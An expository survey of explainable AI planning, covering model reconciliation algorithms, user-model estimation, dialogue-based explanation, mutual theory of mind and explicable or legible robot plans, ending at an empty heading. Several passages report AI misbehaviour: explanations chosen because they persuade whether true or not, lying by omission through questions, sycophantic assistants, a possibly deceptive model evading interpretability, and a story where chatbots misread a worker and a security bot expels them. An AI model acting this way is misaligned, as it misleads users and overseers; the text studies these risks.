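A plan patch can leave out the reason for the plan. Suppose the bridge is open, but traffic makes the crossing take 21 minutes and the driver thinks it takes eight. The app's route follows the ring road and never crosses the bridge, so a plan patch would describe the ring road in detail and omit the bridge traffic, which is the reason for the route.

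To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the algorithm starts from M^R instead and looks for the largest set of differences that the system can safely leave out. For Fetch, leaving out the tuck effect makes the plan look impossible, so the algorithm doesn't test any larger omission that includes it. It can leave out either the arm rule or the crouch rule, but not both. The largest safe omission is therefore one rule, and the explanation consists of the tuck effect and the other rule. Since either rule can be the one left out, a minimally monotonic explanation need not be unique.

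People normally leave things out of their explanations too. Chakraborti and colleagues note that doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But an explanation that accounts for one plan may not help with the next. Suppose Fetch starts another task with its arm already tucked and its torso raised. A person who knows only the arm rule will expect it to drive off at once, but it will crouch first. The minimally complete explanation helped this person judge the original plan, but not predict what the robot would do in the new task. Monotonicity doesn't solve this, because it protects only the plan being explained. Someone who knows both the arm rule and the tuck effect would make the same wrong prediction.

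### How long the search takes

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their algorithms on three standard planning problems: stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), directing a planetary rover (Rover) and delivering packages (Logistics). They created the "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the system's model. The table gives the range over four tasks of each kind.

| Problem | Differences | Minimally complete: updates | Time | Minimally monotonic: updates | Time |
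|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 s | 3–5 | 305–1,101 s |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 s | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 s |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 s | 4–5 | 9–14 s |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the system could leave at least seven of the ten differences out of its explanation. In Logistics it could leave out at most one, so the benefit depends on how many of the differences affect the plan. Logistics was also the only problem where the monotonic search was faster. That search starts from M^R, and it could stop early because leaving out almost any difference made the plan look wrong.

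The time rises steeply with the number of differences. These are the search times, in seconds, for minimally complete explanations in BlocksWorld:

| Task | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| Task 2 | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
| Task 3 | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
| Task 4 | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

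On task 2, going from three differences to ten increased the time from 18 seconds to almost two hours, far too long for the app to produce an explanation before the driver reached the hospital. Other factors also affect the time, since no BlocksWorld search in the earlier comparison took more than 127 seconds with ten differences. One is the size of the answer. Ten differences give 1,024 possible models, but if three updates are enough, the algorithm tests at most 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them.

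Each of those tests is itself expensive, because the algorithm has to solve a planning problem to find out whether a cheaper plan exists. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tried replacing the test with three quicker checks:

- The system's plan works in the revised model.
- The plan has become cheaper than it was in M^H, or the plan the person expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan achieves something that a later action or the goal needs.

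These checks don't guarantee that the plan is optimal. In BlocksWorld and Rover, the explanations were the same size as those from the full search, but the checks saved hardly any time. On two of the Logistics tasks, they cut the time from almost 100 seconds to 36, but returned three updates when the smallest complete explanation has five. So even after those explanations, another plan must have looked better to the person than the system's.

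A faster computer won't remove the underlying difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) turned the task into a yes-or-no question, which is roughly whether an explanation of a given size exists. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, report that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than the better-known NP-complete problems. In outline, the question has this form:

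there is a set of updates X such that the system's plan works after X, and there is *no* plan Y that is cheaper after X

Even checking a proposed solution to the model reconciliation problem is hard, because it means ruling out every better plan. In this respect it differs from an NP-complete problem, where a correct answer can be checked quickly.

### Reconciliation as a logic problem

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, restated the problem in terms of logic instead of planning. The system and the person each have a *knowledge base*, which is a set of logical statements. A conclusion φ follows from the system's knowledge base but not from the person's:

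KB_system ⊨ φ

KB_human ⊭ φ

The aim is to find the smallest set of the system's statements that makes φ follow when the person adds them to their own.

Their worked example uses abstract letters, but it fits the navigation app. Suppose the app has five statements:

- Every route to the hospital uses the ring road or the bridge.
- Crossing the bridge requires the gate to be open.
- The gate is shut.
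- Crossing the bridge requires a toll tag.
- The car has no toll tag.

The driver knows the gate is shut but thinks cars can drive round it. The app's goal is to show the driver that they have to take the ring road.

The algorithm starts by adding none of the app's statements to what the driver knows, and the conclusion doesn't follow. It then looks for a minimal group of statements without which the conclusion wouldn't follow, even if the driver knew all the others. The gate requirement and the toll-tag requirement form such a group, because if the driver knew neither, nothing would rule out crossing. Any successful explanation must therefore include at least one of the two.

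Next, the algorithm tries the gate requirement alone. The conclusion still doesn't follow, since the driver might think there is another way to the hospital. This produces a new group containing only the statement that every route uses the ring road or the bridge, so the explanation must include that statement. The algorithm then tries both statements together. The conclusion follows, and the search ends. The app needs to mention only two of its five statements, because the driver can combine them with what they already know about the gate.

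A *hitting set* is a set that contains at least one member of every group. The algorithm always tries a smallest hitting set, so the first one that works is a smallest explanation. Each failure rules out many candidates at once, whereas the 2017 search must try them one by one.

For a plan of n steps whose actions all cost the same, the conclusion to prove is that the goal can't hold any earlier:

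φ = ¬g₀ ∧ ¬g₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬gₙ₋₁

where gₜ means that the goal holds after t steps. Fetch's plan has four steps, so the person has to be able to conclude that no plan of three steps or fewer would deliver the block. The algorithm checks separately that the robot's own plan works.

Vasileiou and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve planning tasks. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from every action in the person's model, the 2017 search failed to finish any task within 1,500 seconds, while the hitting-set method finished all twelve, taking between 0.2 and 137 seconds. With only one precondition or one effect missing from each action, the two methods took similar times on most tasks. On one BlocksWorld task with one precondition and one effect missing from each action, however, the hitting-set method took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5.

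Adding statements isn't always enough, because people also have false beliefs that contradict the new information. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) therefore writes an explanation as a pair, with the statements to add and the statements to withdraw. For a driver who believes that the bridge is not closed, and that a closed bridge would mean taking the ring road, the pair is

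⟨{the bridge is closed}, {the bridge is not closed}⟩

Vasileiou and colleagues resolve such conflicts before their search begins by removing a minimal set of the person's conflicting statements. When they minimize the size of an explanation, they count only what the person has to add, although giving up a belief may well be harder than gaining one.

Sreedharan and Bercher still described existing methods as "woefully inadequate" in 2026, because most search blindly through the possible models. They recast the problem as a contest between two planners, a leader and a follower, so that existing software can solve it. The leader chooses the updates and then carries out the system's plan in the revised model. The follower wins by showing that the plan failed or by finding a shorter one. If the follower can't win, the updates are a valid explanation. In preliminary tests, this version did better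 than a second one based on planning with uncertain effects. They see the work as a way to benefit from future improvements in planning software, not yet as the fastest method.

### Explaining why there is no plan

These methods all explain why a plan is the best one, but sometimes a person needs to know why the system has no plan at all. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies model reconciliation to this question in hybrid systems, which combine separate steps, such as moving from one room to another, with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) had already extended the logical approach to hybrid planning, but according to Sarwar it explains why a plan works and not why none exists.

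Sarwar's example is a robot that has to carry a box across a warehouse divided into cells. It starts with 10 units of charge and uses 2 per cell, and it can recharge at a station on the way. Some cells are blocked, and in others spilled oil makes the robot use charge twice as fast. The person doesn't know about the oil or about some of the obstacles, and expects a plan where there is none. The robot refutes the person's possible plans one at a time:

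1. Ignore the battery and take a path from start to goal on the person's map. If the robot's map lacks one of the connections, report it and delete it from the person's map.
2. If the path exists on both maps, check whether the battery would last in the person's model. If it wouldn't, the person has no reason to expect this plan, so move on to the next path.
3. If the battery would last in the person's model, check the path in the robot's model, where it must fail. Report the part of the path that causes the failure.

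One of the person's paths goes through a blocked cell, and the robot reports the obstacle. Another passes through two oily cells just before the charging station. If the robot drives in straight lines at full speed from the middle of its starting cell, the trip to the station takes 8 of its 10 units in the person's model but 11 in the robot's.

To find the cause in step 3, the program writes the path as a set of equations and inequalities for position, time and charge. It then extracts a small group of them that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. Here the group corresponds to the stretch from the first oily cell to the station. The program can then discard every other path that contains this stretch.

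Explaining one path took about 0.2 seconds on average, but the number of paths grows very quickly with their maximum length. In one of the warehouse problems, the person's map had 64 possible paths of up to ten steps, and the program processed them in 2.9 seconds. With up to fifteen steps there were 98,862 paths, which took more than three and a half hours. The full explanation then consisted of three missing connections and 41,513 stretches of path on which the battery would run out. That list is too long to be practical to read, and a sentence about where the oil is would replace most of it. Sarwar's program can't produce that sentence because it doesn't correct the person's beliefs about how fast the battery drains, which Sarwar leaves to future work.

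### What the formulation takes for granted

The basic formulation assumes that the system knows M^H. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn M^H, and that the learned model might differ from M^R in form or level of detail. Sreedharan and colleagues add that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is a language for writing planning models). M^H is only the system's estimate of what the person expects. If the estimate is wrong, the system may explain something the person already knows and omit what they need. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) addresses the case where the system doesn't know the person's model.

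The tests make this assumption easy to overlook, because both Chakraborti and colleagues and Vasileiou and colleagues created the person's model by deleting parts of the system's. The simulated person lacks some facts but uses the same concepts as the system. A real driver may think in terms of "the quick way" and "the way past the school" and not know that the app assigns a penalty to each turn.

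The formulation also assumes that the person plans as well as the system does. After an update, the person is supposed to work out that the plan is now optimal, which may be impossible in a task with thousands of alternatives. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition so that the plan only has to come close to the best one:

|C(π\*, M̂) − C\*(M̂)| < δ

With δ at 1.5, Fetch's plan would need no explanation, because it costs only one more than the plan the person expected. This tolerance allows for people who accept slightly worse plans, but it doesn't help someone who has the right model and can't do the calculation. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the system either simplify the problem for that person or let them ask about particular alternatives.

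Model reconciliation also assumes that the person accepts the updates. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that people could instead negotiate, and perhaps correct the system's model, but their algorithm has no step for this. A driver who thinks the app's map is out of date won't believe the app when it reports that the bridge is closed.

The updates have to agree with M^R even where M^R is wrong and the driver is right. If the bridge reopened an hour ago and the app's data are old, the algorithm will still find the smallest update that makes the ring road look best, and a driver who accepts it will replace a true belief with a false one.

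## Finding out what people believe about the system

The navigation app needs an estimate of M^H to pick the right facts to mention, but the driver's own behaviour is a poor guide to it. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people's behaviour reveals the model they use for their own task, which may differ from the model they think a robot uses. A driver who has heard about the closure will avoid the bridge, but may still believe that the app's map shows it as open. Inverse planning could correctly infer this driver's beliefs about the road without providing any information about M^H.

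A system can deal with this by preparing for every M^H the person might have, by learning from other people's reactions, or by talking to the person.

### Explaining to several possible people at once

Sreedharan's group proposed the first approach in 2018. The system writes down M^H as before, but marks the statements it is unsure of as merely possible and gives each a probability. Ten such statements allow 2^10, or 1,024, different human models. The *robustness* of an explanation E is

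R(E) = total probability of the models in which the plan is optimal after E

An explanation with R(E) = 1 is *conformant*, meaning that it works whichever of the models the person has.

The method also works for a system with several listeners, because it can merge their models into a single uncertain one. Suppose the Fetch robot has to explain to two people, Ann and Ben, why it tucks its arm before moving. The explanation involves three facts: moving requires a tucked arm (the arm rule), moving also requires a lowered torso (the crouch rule), and tucking the arm also lowers the torso (the tuck effect). Ann knows none of them, while Ben has read the manual and knows the crouch rule.

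| What the robot tells both | Ann's view of the plan | Ben's view of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The tuck is pointless | It can't work, because the robot never crouches |
| Arm rule | Optimal | It still can't work |
| Tuck effect | The tuck is still pointless | Optimal |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | Optimal | Optimal |

Ann needs only the arm rule and Ben needs only the tuck effect, so the robot has to give them both facts. The same is true for a single listener when the robot doesn't know whether they have read the manual. If it assigns a 70% chance that they haven't, the arm rule alone has a robustness of 0.7, the tuck effect alone 0.3, and the two together 1.

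Checking all 1,024 models would take far too long, but the search only has to check two. The most permissive model resolves every uncertain statement in the way that makes the task easiest, and the strictest model resolves them in the way that makes it hardest. A plan that works in the strictest model works in all of them. Any better plan that works in some model also works in the most permissive one, so if the search finds no better plan there, none exists in any model. In the example, Ann's model is the most permissive and Ben's is the strictest.

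However, merging listeners can produce a model that includes combinations of beliefs nobody holds. Suppose one passenger thinks the bridge is open but knows that the road beyond it is shut, and another knows that the bridge is shut but thinks the road is open. Neither expects to cross the river there, so neither needs an explanation. The merged model also allows for a person who thinks both are open, so the app would give an explanation anyway.

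Conformant explanations can also tell people what they already know. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a rescue robot reports to a commander outside a damaged building. The robot is unsure about four points in her model, so there are sixteen possible models. Its explanation contains three updates, but she already knew one of them, that the robot needs a usable hand to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this redundancy can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

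The robot can shorten the explanation by asking a question first. If it asks whether the commander is aware that a certain path has collapsed, and she says yes, its plan is already optimal in every model that remains, and it doesn't have to explain anything. If she says no, it falls back on the full explanation. An ordinary search for the cheapest strategy would miss this option because it adds up the costs of both answers. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give less weight to the more expensive answer:

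cost = cheaper answer + γ × more expensive answer

With γ at 1, asking the question leads to a total of 0 + 3 = 3 updates, no better than explaining straight away. With γ at 0.5, the total is 1.5, so the question is worth asking if it adds less than 1.5 to that total.

This treats a question only as a way to gather information, but "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" also tells the commander that it has. Likewise, if Fetch asked Ann whether she knew about the crouch rule, she would learn the rule from the question and then need Ben's explanation instead of her own. A neutral question, such as what she thinks the robot must do before it moves, avoids this. Sreedharan and colleagues raise a separate concern that a robot may be lying by omission if it asks questions so that it can leave things out.

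When the system doesn't know what the person believes, it can assume that they only lack some of its facts. At the extreme, it assumes an empty model, in which every plan looks possible. If the driver asks "Why not the bridge?", the app gives the fewest facts needed to rule it out. Assuming too much ignorance does no harm here, since those facts still rule out the bridge for someone who knows more. But a driver who wrongly believes, say, that the ring road is closed may also think the app's route is impossible. Ruling out the bridge doesn't correct that belief, so the driver has to ask about the ring road separately.

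### Learning which explanations work

Asking each new person a series of questions takes time. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* avoids most of this questioning by collecting data from other people in advance, and it never builds M^H, the person's model of the system.

Its example is a warehouse robot that sometimes detours to a station while carrying a box, which puzzles a new employee. The station charges batteries, but the robot also has to take fragile boxes there for inspection. Letting the employee point out the puzzling step is not enough, because the robot might answer that the station recharges it, which doesn't help someone who thinks its battery is full.

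The system instead collects judgments from people who have watched the robot and received various messages about how it works. They mark each step as understandable or not, and a classifier learns to predict their answers:

L(step, messages) = 1 if people would find the step understandable, otherwise 0

To explain a new piece of behaviour, the system chooses the messages that minimize

cost of the messages + α × number of steps that would still be puzzling

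where α sets how much a puzzling step matters. If each message costs 1, α is 3 and the detour is the only puzzling step, saying nothing scores 3. A message that clears up the detour scores 1, and adding another message raises the score to 2.

The researchers tested this with 45 online workers, who watched the robot carry a fragile box with a full battery. They excluded seven who found nothing puzzling before the first explanation. A simple decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers scored 0.935 in cross-validation, in which a model predicts answers held back from its training. The tree also predicted that it would be enough to tell people that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, since they could infer that this box must be fragile. The smallest explanation under the usual definition is longer because it doesn't allow for that inference. Learning from people's reactions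 can therefore capture inferences that a formal M^H leaves out.

The score is hard to interpret because most people would accept much of the robot's behaviour as ordinary, so a classifier that called every step understandable might also do well. The researchers had also taught all the participants the same basic facts beforehand. The test therefore shows that people with similar knowledge react consistently enough for a classifier to learn from, but it doesn't show that the method works for people who know different things. The researchers suggest sorting users into types and training a separate classifier for each, but the system would then have to work out which type a new user is.

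More seriously, the classifier learns which messages stop people from finding a step puzzling, whether or not the messages are true. The researchers acknowledge this and call the similarity between generating explanations and generating lies "troubling".

### Letting the person argue back

In a dialogue, the person can reveal what they believe by objecting. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, set out rules for such a conversation. The system doesn't need to know M^H at the start. The person begins by asking about a decision, and the two sides then take turns, with four moves available:

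- *Query*: the person asks for the reasons behind a statement.
- *Support*: the system gives an argument for it.
- *Refute*: either side gives a counterargument.
- *Understand*: either side acknowledges the other's points, without having to agree.

An argument consists of a conclusion and a smallest set of consistent premises that proves it. A counterargument has premises that can't all be true together with those of the other side's argument. Neither side may repeat an argument, and each has a finite number of statements, so every dialogue ends.

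The worked example uses abstract letters, but the same dialogue could take place between the driver and the app. Suppose the app recommends the ring road because the bridge is closed and no ferry is running. The driver objects that the ring road is jammed, and the app replies that the jam has cleared. When the driver asks for evidence, the app cites roadside sensors that show traffic moving. The driver replies that those sensors lose power whenever the bridge is closed, and the app has already said that it is. The app has no counterargument. Both sides declare that they understand, and the dialogue ends.

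Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue is successful, but success requires only that the decision would follow if the person added the system's arguments to their knowledge base and removed whatever conflicted with them. Here the driver would have to remove the point about the sensors losing power. That makes sense because Vasileiou and colleagues define the knowledge base as what the person thinks *the system* believes. The driver now understands the app's reasoning and may also have found a real flaw in it. But the rules have no step in which the app corrects its own model, so it keeps relying on the dead sensors and recommending the ring road.

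The researchers tested the approach on 97 people, who had to find out why a home robot called Roomie was offline. One group received a single explanation computed with the hitting-set method. The other could choose from four follow-up questions.

| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
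| – asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| – asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference in comprehension is very large, but the single explanation was a weak baseline. The test had four multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would have scored 1 on average, more than three times the single-explanation group's average. The dialogue group also received more information, so the study shows that people learn more when they can ask for more, but not how much of the benefit comes from the argument itself. A single explanation that covered all four faults would have been a fairer comparison.

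A system can also use evidence from a dialogue to build a model of the person. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) starts with a set of possible models, all equally likely, and updates their probabilities after every argument. If the person assigns an argument a probability *p*, the models that agree with the argument share a total probability of *p*, and the rest share 1 − *p*.

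For example, suppose there are eight models and the system gives an argument that fits two of them. The person rates their confidence in it at 0.6. People's stated confidence doesn't match probabilities exactly, so the program converts the rating with a formula that has two adjustable settings for each person, and here 0.6 becomes 0.67. The two models then get a probability of 0.335 each, and the other six get 0.055 each. If the person replies with a counterargument that fits two of those six, and its probability is 0.9, those two rise to 0.45 each and the original pair drops to 0.038 each.

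Tang and colleagues tested the program, Persona, on data from 184 people who had discussed a venue for a company event with an AI assistant. After each round, the participants ranked four views of the venue by how much they agreed with each, and Persona predicted the ranking. In rounds two to four, its predictions were better than those of a version that used the same settings for everyone, but they were not significantly better in round five. Persona was no better than a version without the conversion formula at predicting how strongly people believed particular arguments. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from tracking the conversation and less from adapting to how each person expresses confidence.

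Persona estimated people's beliefs about a venue here, which is a user model and not M^H. The same calculation would estimate M^H if the arguments were about the system. Tang and colleagues plan to use such models to generate more persuasive arguments, and better transparency may or may not help with that goal.

### Working backwards from the question

A person's question often shows what they believe. Someone who asks a robot "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" probably thinks the robot can see such a cup. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to find how the beliefs behind a question like this differ from the robot's. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments.

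The language model picks out the object and the action in the question, then searches the robot's records for them. The robot has a database of the kinds of object it can recognize, a list of the objects it currently detects, and a list of actions that are available or blocked. The search can end in five ways:

| The person asks about | What the search finds | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a pineapple | No such object in the database | The robot doesn't know this kind of object |
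| A purple mug | No such mug among the detected objects | The robot can't see it |
| Cutting an apple | The action is neither available nor blocked | The robot has never learned to do it |
| Pouring into a green mug | The action is blocked | The robot believes it isn't holding the thermos |
| Grasping an apple | The action is available | The robot can do it after all |

The system looks only for the one difference that would explain the question, so it never needs a full M^H. It can also correct the robot, which the standard form of model reconciliation can't do. If the robot says it can't use a microwave because the door is closed, and the person replies that the door is open, the system changes the robot's record. If the robot has missed an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view, or add the object to the list because the person says it is there.

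Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded situations. Its explanations were always right when the robot had failed to detect an object, and right 79% of the time when an action was blocked. Its suggestions for recovering from a missed object were right 78% of the time. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three measures.

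Many of the errors came from the names in the records. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Giving the model a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on blocked actions from 79% to 92%. In another case, the model treated a "greenish mug" as present because the robot had detected a green apple.

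These figures come from a small set of situations, and the same language model that wrote the answers also helped to grade them, although its grades closely matched one researcher's. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations help anyone. The method also depends on people asking questions, and a person who wrongly believes that the robot has seen a hot pan has no reason to ask about it until something goes wrong. Because the robot can accept a correction without checking it, a mistaken user can also introduce an error.

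### When each side models the other

In *mutual theory of mind*, the person and the system each have a theory of the other's mind and revise it in response to the other's feedback. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2021 work by Wang, Goel and others on a virtual teaching assistant. When the app tells the driver that the bridge is closed, the driver learns what the app's map contains. If the driver then says "I know, but I thought your map was old", the app learns that its estimate of M^H was wrong.

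This differs from building a profile of the user once and then relying on it. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, held design sessions with 26 people who build AI products. They concluded that a system with theory of mind should account for the social situation, how quickly mental states change, and differences between individuals. A driver's frustration with the app may last only a minute, so a system that records it as a lasting trait will soon be wrong.

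Mutual modelling can also fail on both sides at once. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a short story about an office worker who asks a company's personnel chatbot for help with a form. The chatbot is several bots, each with its own user model, but the worker thinks it is a single service. The bots pass on only part of what the worker has said, and one of them mistakes the request for an application for disability leave and approves it. A security bot then cuts off the worker's computer access and orders them out of the building. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a user can be wrong about how many agents there are, a mistake that a list of preconditions and costs would miss.

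*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mutual modelling to help people understand language models. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model works out what a user knows and misunderstands about it, as a good teacher would, and uses this to teach the user about itself over several turns of conversation. It also offers clarifications the user hasn't asked for. Language models already form user models without being told to, and Kim and colleagues propose using these for the user's benefit. More traditional methods, which they call *inspective*, examine the model's internal workings.

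One of their examples is a chess program that teaches a player a strategy no human has discovered. The program finds out what the player already understands, sets puzzles just beyond that level, and answers questions. Another is "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's internal workings while talking to it about the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can observe.

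Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge difficulties with their method. It relies on the model's cooperation, so they recommend inspective methods where safety is at stake and the model might be deceptive. Even an honest model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammar rules they follow. Evaluation is also hard because the user's replies shape the explanation, so different people receive different explanations.

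Their suggested test avoids part of this problem. After the conversation, the user sees new inputs and predicts what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse a request, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's behavior. This measures the first part of transparency directly, and a user who has only become more trusting would not score any better.

### Who treats a chatbot as having a mind?

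The methods so far mostly look for differences over facts, such as whether a bridge is open or an arm has to be tucked. People may also believe that a system has feelings, opinions or wishes, which affects how they use it. Yan and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who see a mind in an AI system trust it more.

To study what leads people to do this, they simulated 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. Each simulated user had a basic description, and most also had one of 13 characteristics, such as extraversion or little knowledge of AI. The assistant was neutral, prosocial (it encouraged the user's independence) or sycophantic, and in half of the set-ups it had a "memory" of a few facts about the user. A classifier then labelled each message by who was treating whom as having a mind. A user's message counted as treating the assistant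 this way if it asked "What do you think?" or confided something the user had told nobody else.

Nine of the 13 characteristics made simulated users more often treat the assistant as having a mind. Attachment anxiety, a fear of losing closeness to others, had the largest effect, raising the share of messages that did so by 13.4 percentage points. Extraversion raised it by 12.1 points and an unmet need for social contact by 10.2. Familiarity with AI mattered less, and users with little experience of AI and users with a lot of it both treated the assistant this way slightly more often than the baseline user.

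The assistant's social style had almost no effect on the users, although it changed the assistant's own messages a great deal:

| Who treats whom as having a mind | Sycophantic assistant | Prosocial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User treats the assistant | +1.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Assistant treats itself | +15.2 points | −8.6 points |
| Assistant treats the user | +11.1 points | +6.1 points |

Memory affected users more than style did, at 3.2 points on average. The simulated users hadn't been told that the assistant had any facts about them, and some noticed when it mentioned one and asked how it knew. This is mutual theory of mind on a small scale, because the user sees evidence of the assistant's model of them and revises their own model of the assistant.

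However, these users were language models following a description, and the results depended heavily on which model played them. Attachment anxiety raised the share by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user but by only 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. The overall share ranged from 18% with one simulator to 53% with another, and no characteristic had a significant effect with all four simulators. The results also depended on the measure, since the effect of attachment anxiety fell by about half when Yan and colleagues left out messages that asked for the assistant's view.

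The finding about style is the most likely to mislead. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the AI's attributes mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones. They warn against concluding that a sycophantic assistant is safe and recommend testing the effects of attachment anxiety and unmet social needs on real people first.

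## Acting as people expect instead of explaining

Working out what someone believes and then correcting it takes time. A system can instead leave M^H as it is and change its own behaviour to match it. If a driver expects to take the motorway and a back road is only a minute faster, the app can suggest the motorway, which needs no explanation. The app still has to estimate M^H to know what the driver expects.

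### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which behaviour can be easy to follow. A plan is *explicable* if it is close to one the observer would expect. It is *legible* if the observer can soon tell which goal the system is pursuing, and *predictable* if the observer can tell from its start how it will continue. Explicability and predictability assume that the observer already has a goal in mind for the system, while legibility matters when the observer is unsure of the goal.

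Suppose an office robot that moves one square at a time is going to the kitchen, which is two squares east and two squares north of it. The printer is three squares north of the robot. A corridor also leads from the robot's square to the kitchen in six moves, but is too narrow to turn round in. A colleague watching the robot expects it to take the shortest route and thinks the kitchen and the printer are equally likely goals.

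| Route | Extra moves | Legibility (0 to 1) | Moves before the rest is certain, if the colleague knows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, north, east, east | 0 | 0.56 | 2 |
| East, north, east, north | 0 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Corridor | 2 | 0.98 | 1 |

The route that starts north is explicable, but for two moves the robot could also be going to the printer. The zigzag suggests the kitchen from the first move, but the colleague can't predict the next turn. The corridor makes both the goal and the rest of the route obvious at once, but it looks like a pointless detour. Going east twice and then north twice would be a good compromise. It adds no moves, has a legibility of 0.93 and leaves only one way to continue after two moves.

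For explicability, Sreedharan and colleagues use the distance D between the system's plan π and the nearest plan π′ that the observer expects:

explicability(π) ∝ −min D(π, π′)

In the table, D is the difference in cost. For predictability, they count the ways the observer thinks the plan could continue:

predictability(start of plan) ∝ 1 ÷ number of possible continuations

After two moves, the zigzag has two possible continuations and scores ½, while the route that starts north has one and scores 1. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) uses the probability of each continuation instead of a count.

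The legibility scores come from a formula by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. The robot applies inverse planning to itself, to work out what an observer would infer from its movements:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−(cost so far + lowest remaining cost)) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from the start)

A first move north is on a shortest route to both places, so the kitchen stays at 50%. After a first move east, reaching the printer would take five moves in all instead of three. That multiplies the printer's weight by exp(−2), or 0.14, and the kitchen rises to 88%. The legibility of the whole path is an average of these probabilities for the true goal:

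legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | path up to time t) ÷ Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, so that early clues count for more.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, had already argued that legibility and predictability often conflict. They called motion "predictable" if it matches what an observer would expect given the goal, which is closer to "explicable" here. They scored predictability as exp(−C), where C is the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low. The corridor shows the conflict, since it is the most legible route in the table and the least expected.

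Dragan and Srinivasa tested this by showing 432 people online videos of a hand reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The hand either went straight to its target or curved away from the other object. People tended to identify the target sooner when the hand curved. They found that the straight reach matched their expectations better than the curved one for a human or a simple dot, but not for HERB, a two-armed robot. In a follow-up, five people described how they expected HERB to reach, and each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. To act as people expect, a robot may therefore need a separate M^H for each person, even for a task this simple.

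The formula can keep giving higher scores to wider, more exaggerated curves, but people eventually start to think the robot is doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the motion may depart from the expected one.

### Finding an explicable plan

The system can't just plan with M^H, because the result might not work in practice. It has to choose among plans that work in M^R, and Sreedharan and colleagues have it look for the one with the lowest

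C(π, M^R) + penalty for the distance from π to the nearest expected plan

Cost is one measure of distance. Another is the share of actions that the two plans don't have in common:

D(π, π′) = 1 − (actions in both plans ÷ actions in either plan)

Fetch's four-action plan differs from the plan the person expects only by the tuck, so three of the four actions match and the distance between the plans is 0.25. This measure ignores the order of the actions. Other measures compare the states the plans pass through, or which actions make later ones possible. Researchers can also ask people to score sample plans, then use those scores to fit a formula that combines the measures.

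The search builds plans one action at a time and extends the most expected-looking ones first. It can't stop at the first complete plan, because a later action can make a plan look better or worse. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that looks normal as it turns left and parks, but only then switches on its left indicator. The search therefore continues until it has covered all the plans within a cost limit.

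If the system has no M^H, it can learn from people's reactions, much as the warehouse robot's classifier did. People label each action in sample plans with the task it seems to serve, and an action that gets no label counts as inexplicable. The system can then score a new plan by the share of its actions that it predicts people would leave unlabelled. Chakraborti and colleagues object that people may know what an action is for without having expected it. A person might well label Fetch's tuck "getting ready to move" and still be surprised by it.

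### When no plan fits

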